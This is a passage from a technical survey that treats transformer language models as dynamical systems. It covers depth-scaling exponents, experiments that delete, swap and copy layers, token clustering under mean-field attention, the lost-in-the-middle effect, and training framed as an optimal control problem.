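The 1/L³ prediction holds only if the Euler errors are independent. In the cooling coffee example, the errors all have the same sign, which would give 1/L². The Chinchilla exponent is nearly three standard errors below 2 and six below 3, so it is inconsistent with a fully trained smooth path in either case.

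A variant of the experiment supports this interpretation of the students. Liu and colleagues gave each student layer a more accurate integration scheme than the Euler step. With the smooth teacher, the exponent rose to about 4, but with the irregular teacher it stayed near 1, because a more accurate scheme helps only when there is a smooth path to follow.

Incomplete training is the biggest gap in the argument. Even with a smooth teacher, the exponent starts near 1 and rises to 3 only late in training. When the teacher's output distributions were sharply peaked, the students learned too slowly to converge within the computing budget, and the exponent stayed near 1. The distributions a language model has to learn are often peaked too, because the next word is often almost certain. Liu and colleagues reply that they are interested in how the loss depends on depth after training converges, and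 that the formula has a separate term for the amount of data. But the formula has no term that combines depth and data, which incomplete training of a smooth network would produce.

The angles between updates are inconclusive too. Students of the smooth teacher also had large angles between neighbouring updates, perhaps because of limited training or symmetries in the network, though the angles were smaller than in the other students. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the loss formula from first principles and that some other mechanism could produce the same exponent. They call ensemble averaging the likely explanation, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim.

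### Averaging may have an ODE of its own

Liu and colleagues treat averaging and ODEs as competing explanations, and cite Chizat's theorem for the ODE explanation. But in that theorem, a finite network approaches the mean ODE partly by averaging. The sampling error is of order √(D/(LM)), where M is the number of units per layer, so its square adds a loss of order D/(LM). Developers usually keep M roughly proportional to D, so this extra loss scales as 1/L and doesn't depend on width, which matches the depth term in the Chinchilla fit. The squared Euler error scales as 1/L², so it shrinks faster with depth.

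A loss that falls as 1/L is therefore compatible with an ODE for the average layer. This is an inference from the two papers, not a result of either. It assumes that the limiting network's output is close to optimal, since otherwise the extra loss may not scale with the square of the error. Chizat's theorem also requires an explicit factor on the updates that standard language models lack.

Weak correlation between neighbouring updates is also compatible with such an ODE. Suppose every layer's update consists of a shared part of length 1 and an independent random part of length 3. Neighbouring updates are then about 84° apart, so they look unrelated. Over 100 layers, however, the shared parts add up to a length of 100 and the random parts to only about 30. In Chizat's plots of trained networks with a single unit per layer, the states zigzag around the smooth path of the limit.

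Changing M while keeping D fixed would help to separate the two readings. For example, a 24-layer model could be compared with a 48-layer model whose layers have half as many attention heads and half as many neurons. LM is the same in both, so the depth term should be about the same if the mean ODE's sampling error limits the loss. If only the number of layers matters, as in the fitted formula, the deeper model's depth term should be about half as large. Averaging without an ODE might also depend on LM, if each layer's own error shrinks as it gains units. Distinguishing this from an ODE would then require training models of increasing depth from the same embedding and comparing their states at the same relative depth, since these states approach a common path under an ODE limit.

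Only a rough version of that comparison exists so far. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reduces the states at each layer of eight trained models to two summary numbers. The paths these numbers trace lie close together and end in the same small region. Full states can differ even when their summary numbers match, so this is at most a hint of a common path.

### Removing, swapping and copying layers

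Researchers have also compared layers by deleting or reordering them in a trained model and measuring how much its predictions worsen. Experiments in 2016 showed that residual image classifiers keep working without single layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Models with more layers were more robust, and swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them.

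Suppose two neighbouring layers add f/L and g/L to the state. Swapping them changes the result by only about 1/L², because each update is nearly the same at the slightly shifted state, so a harmless swap is evidence that the updates are small. Replacing the second layer with a copy of the first changes the result by (f − g)/L, which is much larger unless the layers are similar. A harmless copy is therefore evidence that the network is smooth in depth.

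Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, found that swapping never did more damage than copying in any of the models tested, and that the gap grew during training in two Pythia models. Garcia measured damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. In a 24-layer GPT-2 model, copying gave a divergence below 0.1 for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, so most of the layers were close to interchangeable. In Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, the average over neighbouring pairs was 1.13, so smoothness in depth evidently varies a great deal between models.

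*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when the middle layers of a trained language model are skipped, reversed, shuffled, or all replaced with copies of the centre layer. Most of the experiments used Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. Copying did by far the most damage, even more than skipping the layers. If the layers changed smoothly with depth, copying over a short stretch should have been among the mildest changes.

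Another variant gave all the middle layers the same input and averaged their outputs, which worked better than skipping those layers. Feeding the average back in and repeating the process worked better still. This repeated version and shuffling the layers were the two variants that did the least damage. The best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the number of layers being averaged.

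The repeated version is close to using Euler steps to solve an ODE for the average layer, simplified so that the average doesn't change with depth. Sun and colleagues do not describe it this way, but the interpretation explains why an average of many layers can replace the stack when a single layer can't. The interpretation works less well for reasoning. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell steeply under most of the changes, so the order of the layers matters for these problems.

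Different layers also do different jobs. Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages: combining nearby tokens into words and names, building features, turning these into predictions, and sharpening the final choice. Liu and colleagues accept a weaker form of specialisation, in which averaging happens within groups of layers. When they traced how a 36-layer Pythia model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", they found an early group that retrieves facts about the landmark and a later one that extracts "Seattle".

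### How simple is a single step?

If the middle layers all followed one simple law of motion, it should be possible to fit that law to recorded states. A popular tool for this is Koopman theory, which describes a nonlinear system through a linear rule for functions of the state. In practice, researchers often fit a matrix A such that new x ≈ A·x. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) fitted one matrix per topic to all the layers of a model at once. In the middle layers of seven Qwen and Llama models, this matrix explained about 99% of the variance of the next state. In the 36-layer model studied most closely, it explained none at the first layer and 73% at the last. Razzhigaev and colleagues had earlier found a similarly close linear relation between the states of neighbouring layers.

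These figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the state carries over from one layer to the next. In a comparison on five topics, predicting that a layer changes nothing gave an average error of 24.5%, and the fitted matrix reduced this only to 19%. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) instead fits a separate matrix to each layer, on the grounds that each layer applies its own rule, and uses the results to predict whether training will become unstable. This method does not require neighbouring matrices to be similar or a continuous limit to exist.

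Predicting a layer's update is a stricter test than predicting the next state. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026) applied this test to two Pythia models, mostly using average paths. Each average path combines all the places in a text where the same token comes next. For these paths, an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) explained 57–91% of the variance of a layer's update, and only about 3% of the update was non-affine. For individual states, the non-affine share was 17%. Averaging over contexts evidently hides much of the nonlinearity, so a simple law for average paths need not hold for any single text.

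Quemy also tried a stochastic model with a fitted drift and random noise at every layer, much like an SDE solved in steps. Sarfati and colleagues had earlier fitted a simpler version with linear drift. When Quemy simulated whole paths with fresh noise at each layer, the spread of the tokens halfway through the network was only 53% of the real value. When each simulated token instead used one real token's sequence of deviations, the spread stayed at 93–119% of the real value until the final step. Most of what looks like noise is therefore probably a lasting property of the token, which is a problem for an SDE limit of these paths because Brownian motion has independent increments.

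Paths through the layers have already been used to detect wrong answers. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of each update (its velocity), how this length changes between layers, and how sharply the path bends. Velocity was the best of these simple measures, but none was reliable across models and tasks. A small network trained on the full sequence of updates did better, and generalised to new tasks better than detectors that use a single layer.

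However, updates alone are not enough. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), a detector that used only updates picked the right answer to 62.2% of a set of science questions, while a simple classifier that used one mid-network state picked the right answer to 68.6%. Combining updates with partial information about the state improved accuracy on unseen tasks. All these detectors use ordinary differences between layers and would work equally well if there were no underlying ODE.

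### What the layers do to small perturbations

If each layer of a transformer were a small step in solving an ODE, the Jacobian of the layer's output with respect to its input would be the identity matrix plus a small correction. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed exact Jacobians for three large language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio of the correction's size to that of the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 in early layers to 0.52 in late ones. A small step would give a ratio near zero, so by this measure even the late layers are far from small steps.

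Fernando and Guitchounts also checked whether the directions that one layer amplifies most match those to which the next layer is most sensitive. On a smooth path, they nearly coincide. In all three models, the overlap was at or near the level expected by chance, and this was largely true before training as well. Still, a perturbation at the input of Llama 3.1 8B ends up confined to about seven effective directions out of 4,096. In OLMo 3 7B, the number was about 326 before training and 42 after, so the narrowing is learned. This narrowing is not evidence against an ODE, because an ODE can also squeeze its states into a few directions.

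Training can make the steps through depth larger. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, followed six training runs of a 12-layer Pythia model. Between training steps 14,000 and 143,000, the average update grew from 39% to 59% of the size of the state. Skipping a single middle block changed the model's top prediction at 29% of positions at the earlier training step and 37% at the later one. In OLMo-2 7B, by contrast, skipping a block did less damage late in training. In all the models, the order of the blocks from least to most important stayed fairly stable.

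Farid measured how strongly each layer stretches a small perturbation in its most sensitive direction, after allowing for the growth of the state itself. In a 6-layer Pythia model, the average logarithm of this stretch rose from 0.75 to 2.32 during training, so a typical layer went from doubling such a perturbation to multiplying it by ten. In a 12-layer model, it rose from 0.59 to 2.17. The stretch across the whole stack changed much less, because the most stretched directions of successive layers became less aligned. Farid used only eight short prompts, and the pattern may differ in larger models and longer texts.

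Tenfold stretching makes the error bound of Sander and colleagues useless for such a model. In a 6-layer network, this stretching implies that K, the sensitivity in the bound, is at least about 55, which makes the factor (e^K − 1)/(2K) more than 10²¹. The bound assumes that every layer amplifies the errors of earlier layers as much as it can. If the layers of Farid's 6-layer model were perfectly aligned in this way, they would stretch a perturbation by a factor of more than a hundred million, but they actually stretch it by a factor of about a thousand. A useful error estimate for a trained transformer would have to account for this misalignment.

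## Attention as a system of interacting particles

Measurements on trained models usually track one token at a time, but attention makes each token's path depend on all the others. One branch of the theory therefore treats tokens as particles that pull on one another as they move through the layers. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) sets out the model that most of this work builds on, and *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) surveys the results. The central result is that the tokens gather into clusters.

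### From a layer to a law of motion

Transformers normalise their states to keep them at a manageable size. A common method divides each state by its length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. If all these factors equal 1, each token is a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions, where d is the number of coordinates. The inner product ⟨x, y⟩ of two tokens is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and −1 if they are opposite.

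In an attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, with larger weights for better matches. The layer adds this average to the token's state, which is an Euler step of size 1. Letting the steps shrink while keeping every token on the sphere gives the self-attention equation:

dx_i/dt = P_i [ A_i1·V x_1 + … + A_in·V x_n ], with A_ij = exp(β⟨Q x_i, K x_j⟩) / Z_i.

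Here x_i is the state of token i, n is the number of tokens, and t is depth. Q, K and V are the learned query, key and value matrices. A_ij is the share of token i's attention on token j, and Z_i is the sum of the exponentials over all tokens, which makes the shares add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly attention favours the best matches. The projection P_i y = y − ⟨x_i, y⟩x_i keeps only the part of y tangent to the sphere at x_i.

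Most of the theorems concern the simplest case, in which Q, K and V are all the identity matrix at every depth. Every token then moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with more weight on nearer ones. The weights are equal when β is 0, and as β grows they concentrate until each token attends almost entirely to itself and its closest neighbours. The unnormalised model, a variant that is easier to analyse, replaces Z_i with n, so the weights no longer add up to 1.

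Geshkovski and colleagues use continuous time for convenience and state that the same techniques prove their results in discrete time. Small steps therefore matter less here than in the theorems about residual networks, and much less than the assumption that every layer has the same weights.

### The distribution of tokens and its energy

The equation treats all tokens alike, so only their distribution over the sphere matters. If μ is this distribution, then in the unnormalised model

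∂μ/∂t + div(μ·v) = 0, with v(x) = P_x ∫ exp(β⟨x, y⟩)·y dμ(y).

Here v(x) is the velocity of a token at x, and div measures the net flow out of a small region, so the share of tokens in any region changes only as tokens cross its edge. Chizat's mean ODE is also a mean-field description, but it averages over the units of a layer rather than the tokens of a text.

The distribution has an interaction energy,

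E(μ) = (1/(2β)) ∬ exp(β⟨x, y⟩) dμ(x) dμ(y),

which measures how close together the tokens are. It is lowest when they cover the sphere evenly and highest when they all sit at one point. Geshkovski and colleagues show that it never falls as depth increases. The unnormalised model in fact follows the steepest way up: it moves the tokens so that the energy rises as fast as possible for the distance they travel. The model with the usual attention weights does the same under a different measure of distance.

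The equation for μ is also well defined when μ is a smooth distribution, which describes the limit of infinitely many tokens. The standard bound on how far a finite text can stray from this limit is weak. It grows exponentially with depth, and for n randomly placed tokens in d dimensions it starts at about n^(−1/(d−1)). Even with d = 100, halving that starting value would take 2⁹⁹ times as many tokens.

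### Two tokens on a circle

With two tokens on a circle, the state comes down to the angle φ between them. In the unnormalised model each token turns towards the other at speed ½·exp(β cos φ)·sin φ. Its pull on itself has no effect, because it points straight out from the circle. The angle therefore obeys

dφ/dt = −exp(β cos φ)·sin φ.

With the usual attention weights, the equation becomes

dφ/dt = −2 sin φ · exp(β cos φ)/(exp(β) + exp(β cos φ)).

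| | β = 0, either model | β = 10, unnormalised | β = 10, usual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing speed at 120° (radians per unit of time) | 0.87 | 0.006 | 0.0000005 |
| Closing speed at 30° | 0.5 | 2,900 | 0.21 |
| Time to close from 120° to 1° | 5.3 | 18 | about 200,000 |

At β = 10, nearby tokens still approach each other quickly, but distant ones hardly move. If each layer is a time step of size 1, tokens 120° apart would need about 200,000 layers to meet. If a text's tokens start in several well-separated groups, a 100-layer transformer of this kind would pull each group tightly together but keep the groups separate.

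### Why the tokens end at a single point

In three or more dimensions, tokens that start at random positions all converge to one point with probability one, for any number of tokens and any β ≥ 0. This theorem holds with or without normalised weights, but requires Q, K and V to be the identity. The original proof does not work on a circle, but other researchers have since settled that case.

The proof uses the fact that the energy is a smooth function that never decreases. A theorem of Stanisław Łojasiewicz then guarantees that the tokens settle at a stationary point. Many arrangements are stationary, including one with two clusters at opposite poles. However, in three or more dimensions, every stationary arrangement except a single cluster is unstable, because a small push in some common direction brings the tokens closer together and raises the energy. Only exceptional starting positions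 lead to these unstable arrangements.

A second result also gives a speed. Suppose that all tokens start in one open hemisphere, so that some direction w has ⟨x_i, w⟩ > 0 for every token. If V is the identity, they converge to a single point exponentially fast, whatever Q and K are. The argument follows the token with the smallest component r along w, the one nearest the edge. In the unnormalised model, with a_ij for the weight of token j, this component changes at the rate

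Σ_j a_ij (⟨x_j, w⟩ − ⟨x_i, x_j⟩·r) ≥ r·Σ_j a_ij (1 − ⟨x_i, x_j⟩) ≥ 0,

since no other token has a smaller component. No token can therefore leave the hemisphere. The smallest component keeps rising but cannot exceed 1, so it must level off, which requires every ⟨x_i, x_j⟩ to approach 1.

Tokens that start at random are certain to satisfy the hemisphere condition if there are no more tokens than dimensions. With twice as many tokens as dimensions, the probability is one half, and it falls quickly as more tokens are added. A state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so a long document would have many times more tokens than dimensions. The guaranteed rate is also exponentially small in β, which is consistent with the 200,000 units of time in the two-token example.

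### Several clusters for a long time

A model couldn't tell words apart if all its tokens ended at one point. The theory doesn't imply this for realistic depths, because the collapse can take so long. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues prove in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) that tokens starting in well-separated groups stay near an arrangement of several clusters for a time exponential in β, so doubling β roughly squares that time. According to Rigollet, the groups first tighten within a time of order β. Physicists call such long-lived but temporary states metastable.

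The energy rises in steps during this process, staying nearly flat between mergers and jumping when two clusters merge. For large β, the closest pair merges first, since the pull between clusters at angle φ scales as exp(−β(1 − cos φ)). At β = 10, clusters 60° apart attract each other about 150 times as strongly as clusters 90° apart. Two calculations, one for tokens on a line and the other for the evenly spread state, suggest that the number of clusters grows roughly as √β.

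Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, allow more general matrices, let β grow with the number of tokens, and find three stages. First, in a time that doesn't depend on β, the tokens collapse onto a lower-dimensional subspace fixed by the matrix V·Kᵀ·Q, hardly influencing one another. Then, over a time of order β, they either form clusters or spread out evenly within that subspace, depending on the matrices, so attention alone doesn't always produce clusters. Any clusters that do form merge pair by pair over exponentially long times.

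### Normalisation and long contexts

If every pair of tokens starts at the same angle, every pair keeps the same angle as the others, and the whole system reduces to one number, the shared cosine ρ. This is a reasonable approximation for random tokens in many dimensions, which are nearly at right angles to one another. With the usual attention weights,

dρ/dt = 2e^(βρ)·(1 − ρ)·((n − 1)ρ + 1) / (e^β + (n − 1)e^(βρ)).

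In transformers that normalise the state after each update, 1 − ρ shrinks like e^(−2t) near full collapse. In GPT and Llama models, each layer normalises only the input to attention, so the state itself can grow. An update of a given size turns a longer vector less, so the tokens' directions change more and more slowly, and 1 − ρ shrinks only like 1/t². Ignoring constants, 1 − ρ at t = 10 is then 0.01 instead of 0.000000002. Rigollet takes this as support for the practical view that normalising before attention makes better use of depth.

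Long contexts cause a different problem. With β = 10 and ρ = 0.5, a token gives about 60% of its attention to itself in a context of 100 tokens, but only about 0.15% in a context of 100,000. The rest goes to the many other moderately similar tokens. Every token then receives nearly the same average, and the tokens collapse together.

Making β grow with the length of the text, as β = γ·log n, prevents this if γ is large enough. The critical value is γ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 when ρ = 0.5. In that example, for very long texts, the outputs of a single attention layer have pairwise cosine 1 if γ is below 2, 0.8 if γ is 2, and the original 0.5 if γ is above 2. In the last case, attention barely changes the tokens. Several models, including Qwen, use a logarithmic scaling of this kind. The calculation explains why it should help, but the right γ depends on ρ, which varies between texts and layers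 in a trained model.

### The comparison with ALBERT

The usual evidence for clustering in a real transformer comes from ALBERT XLarge v2, a 24-layer language model whose layers all share one set of weights. Its learned normalisation factors are also nearly equal, with a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008, so treating the tokens as points on a sphere is a good approximation. Geshkovski and colleagues fed the model one randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraph and plotted the cosines between all pairs of tokens at different layers. More and more cosines moved towards 1 by layer 24, and the clustering grew stronger when the researchers kept applying the shared layer, up to 48 times.

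The plots come from a single paragraph of text run through ALBERT, the model that suits the theory best. The assumption of shared weights fits Llama 2 7B poorly, as Sun and colleagues' copying experiment showed. ALBERT also has several attention heads per layer and feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. Although the tokens become more alike in the plots, attention may therefore not be the only cause.

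Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*. Tokens not confined to the sphere can shrink to zero or grow without limit, and they derived conditions on the matrices for each outcome. They then trained 24-layer language models with matrices constrained to meet these conditions. When they removed normalisation and the feed-forward networks from the trained models, the lengths of the states shrank or grew as predicted. In a complete model, some groups of tokens still moved in similar directions in the later layers. These results support the equation as a description of attention, though a transformer without normalisation and feed-forward networks is no longer a working language model.

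### Putting back what the model leaves out

The simplified equation omits several parts of an ordinary language model, namely weights that vary with depth, multiple heads, feed-forward networks, causal masking and position encoding. Causal masking stops a token from attending to later ones, and position encoding represents each token's place in the sequence. In 2023 Geshkovski and colleagues described the analysis of multiple heads and feed-forward networks as an open problem. Recent work has added several of the omitted parts one at a time.

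A feed-forward network can make tokens cluster, even though it pushes each token in a direction that depends only on where that token is. In *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026) study the case in which attention repels tokens, so that without a feed-forward network the tokens would spread evenly. They find that for a common type of network on a circle, every stationary distribution consists of finitely many points, so the network creates clusters that attention alone would not. The repulsion still keeps these clusters from merging completely. For large β, a stable cluster narrower than about 1/(2√β) radians can hold at most 57% of the tokens.

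If each layer has its own random weights, all tokens pass through the same random layer and are therefore subject to the same noise. The distribution of tokens then follows its own random equation. Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues studied this case in 2026 in terms of synchronisation by noise, in which shared random perturbations tend to bring particles together. Like other results for random weights, theirs apply most naturally to a network before training.

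With causal masking, the first token attends only to itself, so no other token influences it. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) proves that if the value matrix V is the identity, all later tokens converge to the first. In the paper's simulation of 200 tokens, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and barely moved until at least time 500.

They conjectured that for other value matrices, the tokens end up in at most two clusters. If V has distinct positive eigenvalues, the first token turns towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the conjecture predicted that the others would end up there or at the opposite pole. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) disproved this with explicit examples. In one, V stretches one axis of a plane by a factor of 8 and the other by a factor of 3. The first token settles on the first axis,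 and the second token can come to rest about 143° from the first.

At that resting point, the first token's pull on the second balances the effect of V, which turns the second token towards the opposite pole. As the second token nears that pole, it attends less to itself and more to the first token, which pulls it back. Of 20,000 simulations from random starts, 38% ended with the second token away from both poles. Another of Yi's examples has three stable clusters at least 90° apart.

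These arrangements persist for discrete updates of any step size, not only in the continuous limit. They are also permanent, whereas the clusters in the simplest model only last a long time. Yi proves in several cases that a single cluster returns if the largest eigenvalue of V is repeated. Yi cautions that the results don't predict how many clusters a given language model forms, because trained transformers don't satisfy the assumptions.

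### What training does to the clusters

All these results take the weights as given, although training chooses them to make the output useful. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a model in which only the feed-forward network is trained, and that network can differ at every depth. The attention weights stay fixed, and each token receives its own small random noise. Training minimises the loss at the output plus a penalty on large weights, which makes it a control problem of the kind E described.

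With a small amount of noise, attention has exactly two most-clustered states, at opposite poles of the sphere. Isobe and colleagues measure how far the tokens are from these states by an energy gap that is zero at both. They describe three phases: attention pulls the tokens into a cluster, the tokens stay there for most of the depth, and in the last layers the feed-forward network can push them out again to reduce the loss.

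This order makes sense because it saves effort. Attention clusters the tokens unaided, but if the network pushed them apart early, it would need continued effort to stop attention from pulling them back together. Control theorists call such a solution a turnpike, because most of a long car journey is on the motorway, wherever it starts and ends.

Two theorems support this picture, one for the start of training and one for the end. The first concerns a single step of gradient descent, starting with all tokens in a clustered state and the feed-forward weights at zero. The adjoint shrinks from the output back towards earlier layers, so the last layers receive the largest updates. Isobe and colleagues prove that, for a small learning rate, the energy gap near the output has a lower bound that can grow exponentially towards the last layer. The theorem does not imply escape from the clustered state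 if that state is already a stationary point of the loss.

For weights that minimise the training cost, the second theorem bounds the energy gap at depth t by

C·(e^(−at) + e^(−a(T − t))),

where T is the total depth and C and a do not depend on T. Both terms are tiny in the middle of a deep network, so the tokens must be clustered there. Near the output, the bound allows them to escape but doesn't prove that they do. The theorem also requires a starting distribution that already leans towards one of the clustered states, and a loss that varies little compared with the penalty on weights. It says nothing about whether training finds the best weights.

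Isobe and colleagues ran simulations with 64 tokens on a circle to cover the training in between. At their standard setting, all 20 runs showed all three phases, and so did runs without noise. As depth increased from 40 to 120, the clustered phase got longer but the phases at either end did not. Strong noise blurred the clusters. From a completely random start, the pattern appeared only if the tokens entered one of the clustered states early.

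The pattern partly resembles the measurements on trained models, in which the first and last layers matter most and any single middle layer can usually be removed with little harm. But Pythia's tokens are far from still in the middle layers, which turn their states noticeably. Isobe and colleagues note these similarities but don't claim to explain them. A direct test would track the spread of many tokens through the layers of a trained model and check whether the spread shrinks early and grows again near the output.

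### Why facts in the middle get lost

Language models have often used a fact less reliably when it was in the middle of a long prompt than near the beginning or the end. In *Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon*, Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026) derive this U-shaped pattern from a particle model. Kinetic theory, which physicists developed for gases, describes the statistics of many interacting particles.

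The N tokens move on a circle with causal masking. A position encoding multiplies the pull of token k on token j by exp(−λ(j − k)/N), so recent tokens count for more. A simple decoder picks the possible input token closest to the last token's position at the chosen depth. Accuracy is the probability that this pick matches the original token at a chosen place in the prompt.

For random prompts, the mean-field limit gives the same accuracy for every place. The place of the source token matters only through the small correlation, of order 1/N, between its starting position and the final position of the last token. The researchers solve the equation for this correlation exactly. It is a sum over frequencies, and the term for one frequency, with the source a fraction s of the way through the prompt, is proportional to

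λe^(−λ(1 − s))/(1 − e^(−λ)) · √(c/Y) · I₁(2√(cY)), with Y = log((e^λ − 1)/(e^(λs) − 1)).

I₁ is a standard function, the modified Bessel function of order one, and c grows in proportion to depth. With λ = 1 and c = 1, the formula gives:

| Place of the source token in the prompt | 1% | 10% | 60% | the very end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of its influence on the last token | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.50 | 1.58 |

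Early tokens have an advantage because they influence many later tokens, which pass that influence on. Tokens near the end benefit from the position encoding. Without that encoding (λ = 0), influence falls steadily from the beginning of the prompt to the end. Duerinckx and colleagues prove that the full sum has exactly one minimum inside the prompt if λ is positive and the depth is small enough. In their simulations, the U-shape persisted in higher dimensions with random matrices close to the identity.

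The paper on causal residual transformers mentioned earlier approaches the same effect through adjoints. The kinetic account explains the shape of the curve better than its size. A correction of order 1/N is about a thousandth for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. At fixed depth it shrinks as the prompt gets longer, but users know the effect as a problem with long prompts. The proof also doesn't cover rotary encoding, a widely used method that rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position.

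## Training a transformer as an optimal control problem

In E's control problem, a network's weights steer the state, and the loss is the final cost. For L layers with step size h, the task is to

minimise the average over training examples of Φ(x_L, y) + h·[R(θ_0) + … + R(θ_{L−1})],

subject to x_{n+1} = x_n + h·f(x_n, θ_n).

As before, x_n is the state after n layers and θ_n holds the next layer's weights. Φ is the loss, y is the correct answer, and R, the running cost, is a penalty on the weights.

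### Pontryagin's conditions and backpropagation

Pontryagin's method gives conditions that an optimal choice of weights has to meet. They involve the adjoint p, which is the sensitivity of the final cost to the current state, and the Hamiltonian,

H(x, p, θ) = p·f(x, θ) + R(θ).

The first term is the rate at which the layer's update changes the final cost, and the second is the price of the weights. In continuous time, with depth t running from 0 to T, there are three conditions:

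- dx/dt = f(x, θ), starting from the input;
- dp/dt = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀ·p, ending at p(T) = the gradient of Φ at x(T);
- at every depth, θ minimises H, averaged over the training examples.

The second condition is the adjoint equation, which adjoint matching also uses to steer diffusion models. To derive it, consider a small change δ in the state at depth t. One step later the change has become δ + h·(∂f/∂x)·δ. Both changes must have the same effect on the final cost, whatever δ is, so

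p(t) = p(t + h) + h·(∂f/∂x)ᵀ·p(t + h).

Subtracting p(t + h) from both sides, dividing by h and letting h go to zero gives the adjoint equation. With a finite h, the formula is backpropagation. Sander and colleagues describe the backpropagation equations of a residual network as an Euler discretisation of the adjoint equation.

A two-layer network whose state is a single number shows this in full. Let f = θx and h = ½, so that x₁ = (1 + θ₀/2)·x₀ and x₂ = (1 + θ₁/2)·x₁. The loss is ½(x₂ − 2)², with no penalty. Take x₀ = 1, θ₀ = 1 and θ₁ = 2.

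| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| State leaving the layer | x₁ = 1.5 | x₂ = 3 |
| Adjoint at that state | p₁ = (1 + θ₁/2)·p₂ = 2 | p₂ = x₂ − 2 = 1 |
| Gradient for the layer's weight | ½·x₀·p₁ = 1 | ½·x₁·p₂ = 0.75 |

Differentiating the loss directly gives exactly the same two gradients, even though the steps are large. The ODE with the same weights instead ends at e^1.5, or about 4.48, and its gradient is about 5.56 for each weight. Backpropagation therefore doesn't need a continuous limit, and solving the continuous equations accurately would give the gradient of a different model.

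The conditions also don't guarantee a good optimum. Suppose both weights in the example are −2. Then x₁ and x₂ are 0, the loss is 2, and the adjoints are p₂ = −2 and p₁ = 0. Because x₁ and p₁ are both 0, H is zero in both layers for any choice of weights, so the current weights minimise it. All three conditions hold, and gradient descent would stay at this point, although θ₀ = 0 and θ₁ = 2 would give a loss of zero.

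The identity gives a choice of training methods. One can minimise H layer by layer instead of taking a gradient step, solve the forward and backward equations with a different numerical scheme, or choose a running cost whose effects control theorists already understand. Li and colleagues tried layer-by-layer minimisation on residual networks in 2018.

### A guaranteed optimum, at a price

Bellman's method finds a global optimum because it compares all possible continuations from every state. Its solution is a policy, which picks the control based on the state. A transformer can't choose its weights this way, because it applies the same weights to every token of every input.

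In *An Optimal Control Approach To Transformer Training*, Akman, Saldi and Yüksel solve this problem by taking the distribution of all the training tokens as the state. One choice of weights moves the whole distribution, so a policy can depend on the distribution and still treat every token the same way. A distribution does not record the order of its tokens, so each token's state includes its position. The layers are deterministic, so one can run the policy once on the training distribution, record the weights it picks at each layer, and use them for all later inputs.

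They prove that globally optimal weights exist if the states and weights stay within closed, bounded sets. To find such weights, they round the token states, the distributions and the weights to finitely many values and solve the Bellman equation backwards. The result is close to optimal for the original problem if the rounding is fine enough, and the proof doesn't require smoothness or convexity. The layers stay discrete, so the control problem doesn't involve an ODE.

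The main drawback, as usual with Bellman's method, is the size of the table. Ten tokens in a plane, with each coordinate rounded to ten values, have 10²⁰ possible joint states. For now, the method serves to prove that an optimum exists and to provide a benchmark for other methods on tiny problems.

*Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness* (2026) extends the approach to new data by bounding how much worse the weights that are best for a finite training set can be on the true distribution. It also recasts training as a game in which one player picks the weights and an adversary picks a data distribution close to the observed one.

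### A penalty on the path

Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures*, use control theory to choose a running cost. Their model, the OT-Transformer, takes its name from optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Time in this model is not the layer number. The whole stack of blocks computes one rate of change f, and the state goes through the stack M times:

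X_{m+1} = X_m + Δt·f(X_m, t_m), with the penalty (λ·Δt/2)·Σ ‖f(X_m, t_m)‖² added to the loss.

All the passes share the same weights, so this is a looped transformer. The penalty discourages long paths, and because it squares the speed, it also discourages uneven speed. For example, covering a distance of 4 in four equal steps of unit duration gives a sum of squared speeds of 4, whereas covering it in two steps of length 2 and pausing for the other two gives 8.

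Pontryagin's conditions have a simple solution here if f can be any function at all. The Hamiltonian is P·f + (λ/2)‖f‖², where P is the adjoint, and the best choice is f = −P/λ. Nothing else in the Hamiltonian depends on the state, so P stays constant. Every state then moves in a straight line at constant speed and ends at

X(T) = X(0) − (T/λ)·∇G(X(T), y),

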